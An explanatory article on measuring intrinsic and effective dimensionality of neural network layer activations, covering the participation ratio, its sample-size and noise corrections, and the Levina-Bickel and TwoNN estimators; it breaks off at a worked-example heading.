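# How the dimensionality of image representations rises and then falls through a convolutional network, and how it is measured

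## What it means for a layer's activations to have a dimension

A convolutional neural network classifies an image by passing it through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. One early layer of VGG-16, a much-studied image classifier, produces 802,816 numbers for every photograph. These numbers depend heavily on one another, so real photographs produce only a small fraction of the combinations that would be possible if the numbers were independent. The intrinsic dimension of the layer's output is the much smaller count of numbers needed to identify any one output among those that real photographs produce.

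In 2019 two groups found that estimates of this count rise and then fall through a trained network. Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, measured fourteen networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Recanatesi, Advani and colleagues (2019), in *Dimensionality compression and expansion in Deep Neural Networks*, measured two networks trained on much smaller pictures. In most of the ImageNet networks, the estimate for images of a single category reached 100 to 120 between a fifth and two fifths of the way through, then fell to around ten at the output. Ansuini and colleagues call this rise-and-fall profile a hunchback. Although their networks and images differed, both teams used TwoNN, a 2017 estimator based on distances between neighbouring points, and Recanatesi and colleagues added a second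 method. Huang, Chen and Chung (2026), in *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*, found the same shape with three estimators in four ImageNet networks.

### From an image to a cloud of points

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels enters VGG-16 as 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. The first layers are convolutional, which means that each holds a set of kernels, small grids of weights learned in training. The network slides each kernel across the image, and at every position it multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath and adds up the products. Each sum is an activation, and the sums from one kernel form a map of where its pattern occurs in the image. Using the same small kernel at every position takes far fewer weights than connecting each unit to the whole image. In an example from *An Introduction to Convolutional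 Neural Networks* (O'Shea and Nash, 2015), a unit connected to a 6 by 6 patch of a colour image needs 108 weights, while a unit connected to the whole 64 by 64 image would need 12,288.

A ReLU (rectified linear unit) follows each convolution and replaces every negative activation with zero, leaving the rest unchanged. Every few layers, a pooling step shrinks the maps. The usual kind, max-pooling, keeps only the largest value in each 2 by 2 block, so a quarter of the values remain. The network ends with fully connected layers, in which every unit takes a weighted sum of all the activations in the previous layer. The last layer gives one score per category.

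Units in deeper layers respond to larger patches of the image. With 3 by 3 kernels, a unit in the first layer depends on a 3 by 3 patch, a unit in the second on a 5 by 5 patch, and a unit in the third on a 7 by 7 patch. Early layers can therefore respond only to local properties such as edges and contrast. The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) points out that the patch grows linearly with the number of convolutional layers, so with enough layers it covers the whole image. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) introduced the VGG family, which uses 3 by 3 kernels throughout and has up to 19 weight layers. VGG-16 has thirteen convolutional layers and three fully connected ones.

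Now fix one layer and suppose it has $n$ units. A single image produces $n$ activations, which serve as the coordinates of a single point in an $n$-dimensional space. A thousand images produce a thousand points. That cloud is the layer's representation of those images, and the number of units $n$ is its embedding dimension. These are the embedding dimensions in the copy of VGG-16 that Ansuini and colleagues retrained to recognise 40 computer-rendered objects:

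| Stage of VGG-16 | Embedding dimension |
|---|---|
| Input pixels | 150,528 |
| First pooling layer | 802,816 |
| Second pooling layer | 401,408 |
| Third pooling layer | 200,704 |
| Fourth pooling layer | 100,352 |
| Fifth pooling layer | 25,088 |
| First fully connected layer | 4,096 |
| Second fully connected layer | 4,096 |
| Output | 40 |

The network's architecture determines the embedding dimension, so it is the same for photographs of koalas as for random noise, and training does not change it. At the fourth pooling layer, the embedding dimension is 100,352, but Ansuini and colleagues estimated an intrinsic dimension of about 19.

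### Linear directions

One way to find out how much of the space a cloud fills is to count the straight-line directions in which it spreads. The tool for this is the covariance matrix. For a layer with $n$ units it is an $n$ by $n$ table, and the entry for two units records how far their activations go up and down together across the images. The diagonal holds each unit's own variance. If $x_i$ is the point for image $i$ and $\bar{x}$ is the average of all $N$ points, the matrix is

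$$C = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i-\bar{x})(x_i-\bar{x})^{\top}.$$

The eigenvectors of $C$ are perpendicular directions, and the cloud's coordinates along them are uncorrelated. Each eigenvalue is the variance along its eigenvector. Principal component analysis (PCA) ranks the directions by eigenvalue. A pancake-shaped cloud in three dimensions has two large eigenvalues and one close to zero, so it is roughly two-dimensional.

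Ansuini and colleagues found that in the last hidden layer of real networks (the one just before the output), the eigenvalues shrink smoothly with rank, with no gap at which to stop counting. They therefore counted the number of directions needed to hold 90% of the variance. *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity* (Jazayeri and Ostojic, 2021) gives 80% as a common threshold in neuroscience. The participation ratio needs no threshold because it combines all the eigenvalues in one formula. Measures of this family give the effective dimensionality of the cloud.

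The number of images also limits the dimension that can be measured, whatever the rule. Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* that $N$ points always fit inside a flat space of $N-1$ dimensions if the surrounding space is larger than that. The activations for 500 photographs can therefore span at most 499 linear directions, even in a layer with 802,816 units.

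### Coordinates on a curved surface

Counting directions can overestimate the dimension of a curved cloud. For example, points spread evenly around a circle of radius one have positions $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$. Each coordinate has variance ½ and the covariance between them is zero, so $C$ has two equal eigenvalues and every linear measure returns two. But the circle's intrinsic dimension is one, because the angle $\theta$ alone determines a point's position.

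The number of linear directions that activations fill can exceed their intrinsic dimension by any amount. Adding the coordinates $\cos 2\theta$ and $\sin 2\theta$ warps the circle into a closed curve that fills four directions equally, and continuing up to $\cos k\theta$ and $\sin k\theta$ fills $2k$ of them, but the angle $\theta$ is still enough to locate any point on the curve. Jazayeri and Ostojic describe recordings from mice in which the activity of head-direction cells lies on a ring, with the direction of the head as its one coordinate, but the ring is so twisted that it takes up many linear directions. In the last hidden layer of the image classifier VGG-16, Ansuini and colleagues needed about 200 directions to reach 90% of the variance, while TwoNN gave an intrinsic dimension of about 18.

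A circle is a simple example of a manifold, a set that looks like flat space of some fixed dimension $d$ when one zooms in far enough on any part of it. A rolled-up sheet is another, with $d = 2$. The linear and intrinsic counts agree if the manifold is flat, but the linear count is larger if it is curved. *Strong and weak principles of neural dimension reduction* (2020) therefore concludes that a low linear count is evidence of a low intrinsic dimension, but a high linear count is not evidence of a high one. This holds when the linear count includes every direction the cloud occupies. A thresholded count can be lower than the intrinsic dimension. For example, a cigar-shaped cloud with variances of 100, 1 and 1 along its three axes has 98% of its variance in one direction, so the 90% rule gives a count of one, even though it takes three coordinates to specify a position inside the cigar.

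The assumption that natural images lie on or near a low-dimensional manifold is usually called the manifold hypothesis. In one version, all the images share a single manifold, while in the other, each category has its own and the data form a union of separate pieces. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, cite evidence for the second version in common image datasets, where the estimated dimension differs between categories. Recanatesi and colleagues also treat the images of each category as forming one class manifold in every layer, and they estimate each manifold's dimension separately before averaging.

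The same term can mean different things in different fields. Ansuini and colleagues use "embedding dimension" for the number of units in a layer. Jazayeri and Ostojic call that number the ambient dimension and use "embedding dimension" for the number of linear directions that the activity fills. The lecture notes *Statistical physics, Bayesian inference and neural information processing* (2023) likewise define embedding dimension as the dimension of the smallest flat space containing the manifold. The "intrinsic dimension" of a training problem is a different quantity, the number of parameters that training must be free to vary to reach a solution. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, and Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues (2026) made it mathematically precise in *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*.

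### True and estimated dimension

The intrinsic dimension has an exact definition that needs no coordinates. Draw a small ball around a point on a circle and double its radius: the ball now holds about twice as much of the circle. On a flat sheet it holds four times as much, and on a $d$-dimensional manifold $2^d$ times. The exponent is the dimension. Schulte and Rügamer write it as

$$d(x) = \lim_{r \to 0} \frac{\log \mu(B(x,r))}{\log r},$$

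where $B(x,r)$ is the ball of radius $r$ around the point $x$ and $\mu$ is the share of the data distribution that falls inside it. Mathematicians have several other definitions, but Binnie and colleagues show that on a smooth manifold the standard ones all give the same number.

The limit requires ever smaller balls, but with finitely many images, a small enough ball contains only its own centre. Binnie and colleagues also point out that a single curve can pass through any finite set of points if it bends sharply enough, so the points alone cannot rule out a dimension of one. They conclude that a dataset has no intrinsic dimension. Only the underlying set from which the points came has one, and an estimator is a procedure for guessing it from a sample. At a minimum, they require an estimator to be consistent, meaning that its guess should converge on the true value as the number of points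 grows without limit. Because consistency concerns infinite data, it gives little assurance about an estimate from 500 photographs.

Every measurement of dimension stops at some finite radius. According to the review *Manifold learning* (2023), a larger radius brings more bias and a smaller one more variance. The dimension itself can also depend on scale. Recanatesi and colleagues give the example of a sheet of paper, which has three dimensions at the scale of its molecules and two at the scale of a drawing, however it is folded. Noise in the data, like the thickness of the paper, adds spurious dimensions at short range. Curvature distorts the estimate at long range, and there may be no distance in between at which both effects are negligible. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) reports that some researchers have therefore stopped seeking the true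 dimension and instead look for one that describes the data adequately at the chosen scale. Measurements on network layers are probably best read this way too.

The distinction between estimated and true dimension matters for the rise-and-fall profile for two reasons. First, Ansuini and colleagues warn that their estimates are lower bounds once they exceed about 20, and the whole peak lies far above that. Second, Schulte and Rügamer have proved that the true dimension cannot increase from one layer to the next in networks of this kind, so a growing true dimension can't explain the rise in the estimates.

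### Choices that come before the measurement

To measure how dimensionality changes through the network, you first have to choose which quantity to measure. Effective dimensionality and intrinsic dimension capture different properties, so 200 and 18 are both defensible values for the same layer of VGG-16.

The measured dimension also depends on the estimator, more than its users may expect. Huang and colleagues ran two versions of one method on the same activations, differing only in how they compared the angles between neighbouring points with a simulated reference. At the peak layers of their four networks, one version gave values between 17 and 37 and the other between 115 and 248. The shape of a curve from a single estimator may hold despite such differences, but the height of its peak means very little on its own.

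The measured dimension also depends on which images are used. Ansuini and colleagues measured dimension across the layers using 500 images from each of seven categories, one category at a time, which gives the dimension of a single class manifold. For the last hidden layer, they also used about 2,000 images from all the ImageNet categories mixed together, which gives the dimension of a mixture of many class manifolds. The kind of image matters too, since a small network trained on handwritten digits showed no initial rise in dimension.

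Most studies measure only some of a network's layers. Ansuini and colleagues measured the pooling layers, the fully connected layers and, in networks of the ResNet family, the end of each block. A measurement just before a ReLU can differ from one just after it. Recanatesi and colleagues found that the ReLU alone multiplied the estimate by about 1.16 on average. To compare networks with different numbers of layers, Ansuini and colleagues plotted the estimates against relative depth, which is a layer's position divided by the total number of layers.

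The last step is to run controls. An untrained copy of the network shows how much of the profile comes from the architecture alone, and a copy trained on shuffled labels shows whether the fall depends on a real relationship between images and labels. Synthetic data of known dimension test the estimator. Layer width, or embedding dimension, also needs a control, because in VGG-16 it too climbs steeply at first and then declines. Recanatesi and colleagues chose networks whose width stays as constant as possible. They also doubled the number of units in each layer of one network, which changed the estimates only slightly.

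## Computing the participation ratio and related measures

The participation ratio summarizes the eigenvalues of a layer's covariance matrix as one number, an effective count of the linear directions in which the activations spread. It takes only a few lines of code to compute, but the plain formula underestimates dimensionality when there are too few images and overestimates it when the activations are noisy. Both errors can be large enough to distort the measured change in dimensionality across layers.

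### The formula

Take the activations of $N$ images in a layer of $n$ units and arrange them in a table with one row per image and one column per unit. Subtract each column's mean from its entries, which centres the cloud on the origin. Then form the covariance matrix $C$ and find its eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$. The participation ratio is

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

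If $k$ eigenvalues have the same value $c$ and the rest are zero, the numerator is $k^2c^2$ and the denominator is $kc^2$, so the ratio is $k$. If the non-zero eigenvalues are unequal, the ratio is less than their number. For the eigenvalues 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1, the sum is 8 and the sum of squares is 20, so the ratio is 64/20 = 3.2, although the cloud extends in five directions. The ratio always lies between one and the number of non-zero eigenvalues.

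A single large eigenvalue can dominate the participation ratio. A hundred eigenvalues of 1 give a ratio of 100. If one of them grows to 100 and the other 99 stay the same, the sum is 199, the sum of squares is 10,099, and the ratio drops to about 3.9. If $p_i$ is the share of the total variance in direction $i$, the ratio equals $1/\sum_i p_i^2$. A direction with half the variance contributes a quarter to this sum, so the ratio cannot exceed four however many other directions there are. A rise in the ratio from one layer to the next can therefore mean that new directions have appeared or that one dominant direction, such as overall brightness, has shrunk.

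Centring matters for the same reason. Activations are never negative after a ReLU, so the cloud lies away from the origin, and without centring this offset acts like an extra, very large direction. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), which applies the measure to numerical representations of text, reports smaller values without centring because the mean direction dominates the spectrum. Centring usually subtracts each unit's mean across images, but one can instead subtract each image's mean across units. In *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) call the first result task dimensionality and the second neuron dimensionality. The two generally differ, and they recommend task dimensionality for studying how a system encodes a set of stimuli.

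For the early VGG-16 layer with 802,816 units, the covariance matrix would have more than 600 billion entries. The participation ratio can instead be computed from the $N$ by $N$ table of inner products between centred images, which has the same non-zero eigenvalues up to a constant factor that cancels in the ratio. With 500 images, this table is only 500 by 500. The eigenvalues don't need to be computed either, because their sum equals the sum of the table's diagonal and the sum of their squares equals the sum of all its squared entries.

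Multiplying every activation by the same constant leaves the ratio unchanged, but rescaling units separately, for example to give each the same variance, does not. The ratio also depends on whether the formula is applied to eigenvalues or singular values. Ratzon and Barak (2025), in *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning*, apply it to the singular values of a regression matrix. The singular values of a centred activation table are, up to a constant, the square roots of the covariance eigenvalues, and taking square roots makes the values more even, which raises the ratio. For the spectrum with one eigenvalue of 100 and 99 eigenvalues of 1, the ratio is about 60 when computed from singular values and 3.9 when computed from eigenvalues. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, uses the formula for a different quantity, the effective number of text fragments that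 drive one unit of a language model.

### Variance counts and effective rank

The most familiar alternative to the participation ratio is the number of principal components needed to explain 90% of the variance. It is easy to interpret, but the 90% threshold is arbitrary.

Janik and Witaszczyk (2020), in *Complexity for deep neural networks and other characteristics of deep feature representations*, avoid the threshold by treating the shares $p_i$ as probabilities and taking the exponential of their entropy:

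$$\exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right).$$

Some papers call the exponential of the entropy of the variance shares the effective dimension, and others call it the effective rank. With $k$ equal shares the entropy is $\ln k$, so the effective rank is $k$, the same as the participation ratio. Otherwise the effective rank is always larger, because the participation ratio squares the shares, which gives small ones less weight than the entropy does.

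Here are the three measures on five spectra:

| Eigenvalues | Participation ratio | Effective rank | 90% count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 5 |
| 100, 1, 1 | 1.04 | 1.1 | 1 |
| One hundred of 1 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| One of 100, ninety-nine of 1 | 3.9 | 19.7 | 81 |
| 1, 1/2, 1/3, … , 1/1000 | 34 | 180 | 473 |

The last spectrum is the most like a real layer, because it shrinks smoothly with rank. Its three values are all correct, even though they differ by a factor of up to 14. Chun and colleagues mention a rule of thumb that the N largest directions, where N is the participation ratio, typically hold 70–80% of the variance. In this spectrum the top 34 hold only 55%, so it is safer to check the rule.

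For convolutional layers, the definition of a data point can matter as much as the choice of measure. Janik and Witaszczyk treat each position in a layer's feature maps as a data point, with one coordinate per kernel. The result measures the variety of local patterns instead of whole images, and it cannot exceed the number of kernels, which is between 16 and 64 in the network they studied. Their values are therefore not comparable with those computed using one data point per image.

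### Use in neuroscience

The Hivemind paper credits the participation ratio to Bell and Dean in 1970 and to Gao, Trautmann and colleagues (2017), in *A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement*. Neuroscientists had often found that a few directions held most of the variance in recordings of many neurons, and Gao and colleagues wanted to know whether this reflected the brain or the experiment. They analysed recordings from the motor and premotor cortex of two monkeys reaching towards eight targets. The participation ratio was 7.1 for 109 neurons in one monkey and 4.6 for 42 neurons in the other.

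They then proved an upper limit on this number. Neural activity takes time to change, so in a short movement it can turn in only a few new directions. In the first monkey, a reach lasted about 600 milliseconds and activity stayed similar for about 126 milliseconds. Activity also stayed similar for reach angles within about 1.82 radians of each other, out of a full circle of $2\pi$. The limit is the product of the two ratios with a constant of $2/\pi$:

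$$\frac{2}{\pi}\times\frac{600}{126}\times\frac{2\pi}{1.82}\approx 10.5.$$

For the second monkey, the limit is 8.6. The participation ratio cannot exceed this limit or the number of neurons. Gao and colleagues concluded that the simple task and smooth activity were enough to explain the low dimension. When they discarded up to two thirds of the first monkey's neurons and looked at separate slices of the data, the dimension hardly changed.

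A low participation ratio in a layer with 100,000 units may likewise reflect the images more than the layer. For a finite set of separate stimuli, the theory's upper limit on dimensionality is the number of stimuli, and the estimate starts to be too low well before it reaches that limit.

### Why too few images make the estimate too low

The size of the shortfall is easiest to derive for Gaussian data. Suppose the $N$ points $x_i$ are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero. Let $S_1$ be the sum of the true eigenvalues and $S_2$ the sum of their squares, so that the true ratio is $S_1^2/S_2$. In the sample, the sum of squared eigenvalues is

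$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}(x_i\cdot x_j)^2.$$

This sum contains $N(N-1)$ pairs of different images, and each has an expected value of $S_2$, which is the quantity wanted. It also contains $N$ terms in which an image is paired with itself. Each of these is the fourth power of the point's length, with an expected value of $S_1^2 + 2S_2$, which is far larger. The average over all the terms is

$$S_2 + \frac{S_1^2 + S_2}{N}.$$

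The numerator of the participation ratio stays close to $S_1^2$. Dividing by it, and dropping a term that is small when the true ratio is large, gives

$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{plain}}} \approx \frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}} + \frac{1}{N}.$$

A true participation ratio of 100 therefore gives an estimate of about 50 with 100 images, 83 with 500 and 91 with 1,000. The bias comes entirely from pairing images with themselves.

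The other measures have the same problem. *Modified estimator of the contribution rates of population eigenvalues* (2011) shows that when the true eigenvalues are close together, the largest sample eigenvalues account for too much of the variance and the smallest for too little, often by more than half of the true share. For 100 equal eigenvalues and 100 images, the standard theory of random covariance matrices predicts that about 51 directions will account for 90% of the variance, when the correct number is 90. The effective rank comes out near 61 instead of 100.

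Across layers, this bias lowers the estimate most at the peak. Suppose the true participation ratio rises from 20 to 200 and then returns to 20. With 500 images, the estimates would be about 19, 143 and 19. With 50 images, they would be about 14, 40 and 14, so a tenfold rise would look like a threefold one. The bias distorts the relative heights of the layers but preserves their order, at least under the Gaussian assumption.

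Rearranging the formula to solve for the true value works when there are many more images than dimensions. It fails near the ceiling, where a small change in the estimate greatly changes the result. With 100 images, an estimate of 90 implies a true value of 900, and an estimate of 95 implies 1,900.

### The estimator of Chun and colleagues

Chun and colleagues extend the bias formula to the case in which the units are also a sample from a larger population, as in a brain recording:

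$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{plain}}} \approx \frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}} + \frac{1}{N} + \frac{1}{n}.$$

The formula relating the measured participation ratio to its true value, the number of images $N$ and the number of units resembles the law for parallel resistors, where the smallest resistance has the most influence on the total. Sampling units can also matter in artificial networks, when researchers keep only a random subset of a large layer to save memory. With 500 images and 1,000 randomly chosen units, a true participation ratio of 100 is measured as about 77. The formula assumes that overall response strength is similar across images and across units. If a few images produce much stronger responses than the rest, the effective number of images is smaller than $N$ and the bias is worse.

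Their estimator removes the source of the bias directly instead of rearranging this formula. It works in four steps.

1. **Write both parts of the ratio as averages of products.** Let $K_{ij}$ be the product of the activations for images $i$ and $j$, averaged over units. Before centring, the numerator is the average of $K_{ii}K_{jj}$ over pairs of images, and the denominator is the average of $K_{ij}^2$.

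2. **Leave out repeated images.** Averaging only over pairs in which $i$ and $j$ differ removes the self-pairings that caused the bias. What remains are products of independent draws, and their averages have the right expected value for any distribution of images, Gaussian or not.

3. **Centre without subtracting the sample mean.** The sample mean contains every image, so subtracting it would make the rows depend on one another again. The estimator instead expands the centred formula into separate terms, with $i$, $j$, $l$ and $r$ always standing for different images:

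$$A = \langle K_{ii}K_{jj}\rangle - 2\langle K_{ii}K_{jl}\rangle + \langle K_{ij}K_{lr}\rangle,$$

$$B = \langle K_{ij}^2\rangle - 2\langle K_{ij}K_{jl}\rangle + \langle K_{ij}K_{lr}\rangle.$$

4. **Treat sampled units the same way.** Each term multiplies two averages over units, so a unit can also meet itself. If the units are a sample, the estimator keeps only the products in which the two units differ. The corrected participation ratio is then $A/B$.

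The last terms involve four different images, and 500 images can form about 62 billion ordered groups of four. Instead of looping over these groups, the calculation sums over all combinations and then subtracts those in which an image repeats. With two indices, for example, the sum over different images is the full sum minus the diagonal. The amount of computation grows with the size of the data at the same rate as for the plain estimate. Chun and colleagues have published their code.

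$A$ and $B$ are both unbiased, but their ratio has a bias, which is usually small. The main error in the plain estimate grows with the square of the true dimension, and the correction removes it. The smaller error that remains is proportional to the true dimension, and it disappears if the images and the activations are sufficiently symmetric.

When every unit of a convolutional layer has been recorded, the estimate needs correcting only for the sampling of images. Correcting for the sampling of units as well would estimate the dimension of a hypothetical, infinitely wide layer with units of the same kind. The difference is usually negligible for a layer with thousands of units, but it could matter for an output layer with 40.

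The correction works because sums of powers of eigenvalues are averages of simple products. The effective rank and the 90% count do not have this form, so for them one can estimate the true eigenvalues first, as *Spectrum Estimation* (2014) does for data with many variables, and then compute any measure from those estimates.

### Tests on synthetic data, recordings and a language model

For the first test, Chun and colleagues generated data with a true participation ratio of 50 and added a little noise. They varied the number of images while keeping 100 units, then varied the number of units while keeping 200 images. The corrected estimate stayed close to 50 over wide ranges of both, with a slight bias when either number was very small. With 200 images and 100 units, the bias formula predicts an uncorrected estimate of about 29.

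No one knows the true dimension of a brain recording, so the test was whether a small part of a dataset gave the same estimate as the whole. The data were responses to natural images from the visual cortex of mice, macaques and humans, recorded by calcium imaging, electrodes and functional MRI. The fully corrected estimate stayed nearly constant as images or units were removed, while the uncorrected one changed the most. Correcting only for images made the estimate stable when images were removed but not when units were, and correcting only for units did the reverse. This is good evidence that the correction removes the effect of sample size, but a stable estimate could still be wrong for another reason, such as noise.

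They also measured the language model Llama 3 on up to 483 sentences in each of nine languages. Because they recorded all 4,096 units in each layer, only the correction for the number of sentences made a difference, as expected. With a tenth of the sentences, the uncorrected estimates were far too low but still showed the overall shape of the profile across layers. The corrected estimates showed finer differences between layers.

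### Noise

Noise has the opposite effect to a small sample. Suppose a signal varies equally in 10 directions, with a variance of 1 in each, and 1,000 units record it. The participation ratio is 10. Now add independent noise with a variance of 0.1 to every unit. Ten eigenvalues rise to 1.1 and the other 990 rise from zero to 0.1, so the ratio becomes

$$\frac{(11 + 99)^2}{12.1 + 9.9} = 550.$$

As the noise grows, the ratio approaches the number of units. Averaging repeated measurements lowers the ratio only slowly. Ten repeats reduce the noise variance to 0.01, but the ratio is still about 39.

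A split-half covariance works better than the ordinary covariance. It requires showing each image at least twice, dividing the repeats into two halves, and averaging each unit's activation within each half. Each entry in the matrix is the covariance between one unit's activation in the first half and another unit's activation in the second. The signal is the same in both halves but the noise is independent, so the products of the noise average to zero and only the signal's covariance remains. The resulting matrix may not be symmetric, but averaging it with its transpose makes it symmetric.

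On its own, this removes the noise from the matrix only on average. In a finite sample each entry still fluctuates, and squaring the entries turns those fluctuations into a positive error in the denominator, which can make the estimate too low. Chun and colleagues therefore combine the two ideas by taking one image's activation from the first repeat and the other's from the second in every product, while still leaving out repeated images and units. The method needs only two repeats, but it assumes that the noise in the two repeats is unrelated, so it does not remove slow drift that affects both.

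A trained image classifier normally gives identical activations each time it processes the same image, so its layers have no trial-to-trial noise. Correcting for this noise matters when comparing a network's profile with a brain's, because noise could make a brain area look higher-dimensional than it is.

### Local dimension

A small enough piece of a curved manifold is almost flat, so the participation ratio of the points in it agrees with the intrinsic dimension. Chun and colleagues use this to make their estimator local. They compute the corrected ratio for the points within a radius $r$ of a chosen point, then average the results over all choices of that point. To keep neighbours that lie along the manifold, they measure distance relative to the local covariance, which shortens distances in directions where the nearby points are spread out.

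The sample-size correction is essential here because a small ball may contain only a handful of points, and the formula needs at least four different images. In a test on a noisy curved manifold of known dimension, the corrected local estimate approached the true value as the radius shrank. The uncorrected estimate was too low, and the TwoNN estimate was much too high because of the noise. TwoNN also gave a much higher value than the corrected local estimate on recordings from macaque visual cortex, where the true dimension is unknown.

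## Estimating intrinsic dimension from distances between neighbours

TwoNN and related estimators use the fact that, on a $d$-dimensional manifold, the number of points within a small distance $r$ of a given point grows as $r^d$, so they do not need a covariance matrix. The definition of true dimension relies on the same fact.

An older way to use this fact is to count the pairs of points closer than $r$ for many values of $r$, plot the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of $r$, and take the slope of the straight part. This slope, called the correlation dimension, depends on which part of the curve one takes to be straight. Levina and Bickel (2004), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*, found two straight parts in the curve for a video of a rotating hand, one giving a dimension of about 20 and the other about 4. They replaced the plot with a statistical model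 of the distances.

### The Levina-Bickel estimator

For a point $x$ in the cloud, $r_1$ is the distance to its nearest neighbour, $r_2$ the distance to the next, and so on. We assume that within a small radius $R$ of $x$ the manifold is almost flat and the points lie independently at random, with an average of $\rho$ points per unit of volume. The number of points in any region within that radius then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard law for counts of independent random events. A ball of radius $r$ has volume $V_d r^d$, where $V_d$ is the volume of the unit ball in $d$ dimensions, so it contains $\rho V_d r^d$ points on average. As $r$ grows, new points appear at the rate $\rho V_d\, d\, r^{d-1}$.

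If $K$ points lie within $R$, the log-likelihood of their distances is the sum of the logarithms of this rate at each distance, minus the expected number of points:

$$\ell(d,\rho)=\sum_{j=1}^{K}\ln\left(\rho V_d\, d\, r_j^{\,d-1}\right)-\rho V_d R^d.$$

At the maximum over $\rho$, the expected number of points equals the observed number, so $\rho V_d R^d = K$. Substituting this and maximizing over $d$ gives

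$$\frac{K}{d}=\sum_{j=1}^{K}\ln\frac{R}{r_j}.$$

The density has dropped out, so nobody needs to know it. In practice it is easier to fix the number of neighbours $k$ than the radius. With $R = r_k$, the $k$-th neighbour lies on the edge of the ball and contributes $\ln 1 = 0$. The other $k-1$ neighbours give the estimate at $x$:

$$\hat{d}_k(x)=\left[\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\ln\frac{r_k}{r_j}\right]^{-1}.$$

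The formula works because most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies near its surface. When points are scattered evenly through such a ball, nearly all of them are about as far from the centre as the outermost one, so the logarithms are small and their reciprocal is large. Under the model, each logarithm has an exponential distribution with mean $1/d$.

An estimate from one neighbourhood is noisy. Levina and Bickel give its variance as about $d^2/(k-3)$ for dimension $d$ and $k$ neighbours, so with 20 neighbours the standard deviation is about 24% of the dimension. They therefore averaged the estimates over all the points in the dataset and over values of $k$ from 10 to 20.

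### Why the average should be harmonic

Levina and Bickel took the ordinary mean of the local estimates. Each local estimate is inversely proportional to a noisy sum of logarithms, so a sum that happens to be small gives a very large estimate that no small one can offset. Under the model, the expected value of $\hat{d}_k(x)$ is $d$ multiplied by $(k-1)/(k-2)$. This is an overestimate of 6% for $k=20$ and 100% for $k=3$, and adding more images does not reduce it. For $k=2$ the expected value is infinite. The averaging rule explains much of why Levina and Bickel saw unreasonably high estimates at very small $k$ in their simulations.

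In a 2005 comment, David MacKay and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed averaging the reciprocals instead:

$$\hat{d}_k=\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{\hat{d}_k(x_i)}\right]^{-1}.$$

This is the harmonic mean of the local estimates. If all $N$ points share one dimension, their log-likelihoods add up, and this value maximizes the total. For two local estimates of 5 and 20, the ordinary mean is 12.5 and the harmonic mean is 8.

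Schulte and Rügamer describe harmonic averaging as the usual practice, and recent work such as *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Earth Representations* (2025) follows it. But the argument for it assumes that all the points have the same dimension. If half the points lie on a 5-dimensional manifold and half on a 20-dimensional one, the harmonic mean is 8, which is wrong for both halves. *Regularized Maximum Likelihood for Intrinsic Dimension Estimation* (2012) reports that, in a simulation where the data had two different intrinsic dimensions, the harmonic mean was too low and the ordinary mean too high. This is one reason to estimate the dimension of each image category separately.

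### Deriving TwoNN

The Levina-Bickel formula requires the density to stay constant out to the $k$-th neighbour. Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, reduced this distance as far as possible by using only two neighbours. Their derivation compares two volumes around each point, the ball that reaches to the nearest neighbour and the shell between the nearest neighbour and the next:

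$$v_1=V_d\,r_1^{\,d},\qquad v_2=V_d\left(r_2^{\,d}-r_1^{\,d}\right).$$

As a ball expands through randomly scattered points, the volume it adds before reaching the next point behaves like the waiting time between random events. If the density $\rho$ is constant, $v_1$ and $v_2$ are therefore independent and exponentially distributed with mean $1/\rho$. The probability that $v_2/v_1$ exceeds $s$ is then $1/(1+s)$, which does not depend on $\rho$.

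Now let $\mu = r_2/r_1$. (In the definition of true dimension, $\mu$ stood for a share of the data. Here it is a ratio of distances.) The unit-ball volume cancels and $v_2/v_1=\mu^d-1$, so the probability that $\mu$ exceeds $t$ is $t^{-d}$. Differentiating gives the density of $\mu$:

$$f(\mu)=d\,\mu^{-(d+1)},\qquad \mu\ge 1.$$

Because $\rho$ does not appear, ratios from crowded and sparse parts of the cloud follow the same distribution and can all be used in one estimate.

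Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021) state in *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* that this law is a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1 and a shape parameter of $d$. Ansuini and colleagues write the same density but call it a Pareto distribution "with parameter $d+1$", which is the exponent in the density and not the usual shape parameter. If a statistics package is used to fit the distribution, the fitted shape is already the estimated dimension, and subtracting one from it would make the estimate too low.

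The likelihood of $N$ independent ratios is the product of their densities, and its logarithm is $N\ln d-(d+1)\sum_i\ln\mu_i$. Setting the derivative with respect to $d$ to zero gives

$$\hat{d}=\frac{N}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln\mu_i}.$$

This is the Levina-Bickel estimator for $k=2$ with harmonic averaging. Denti and colleagues replace $N$ with $N-1$ in the numerator, which removes a small upward bias.

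### A worked example

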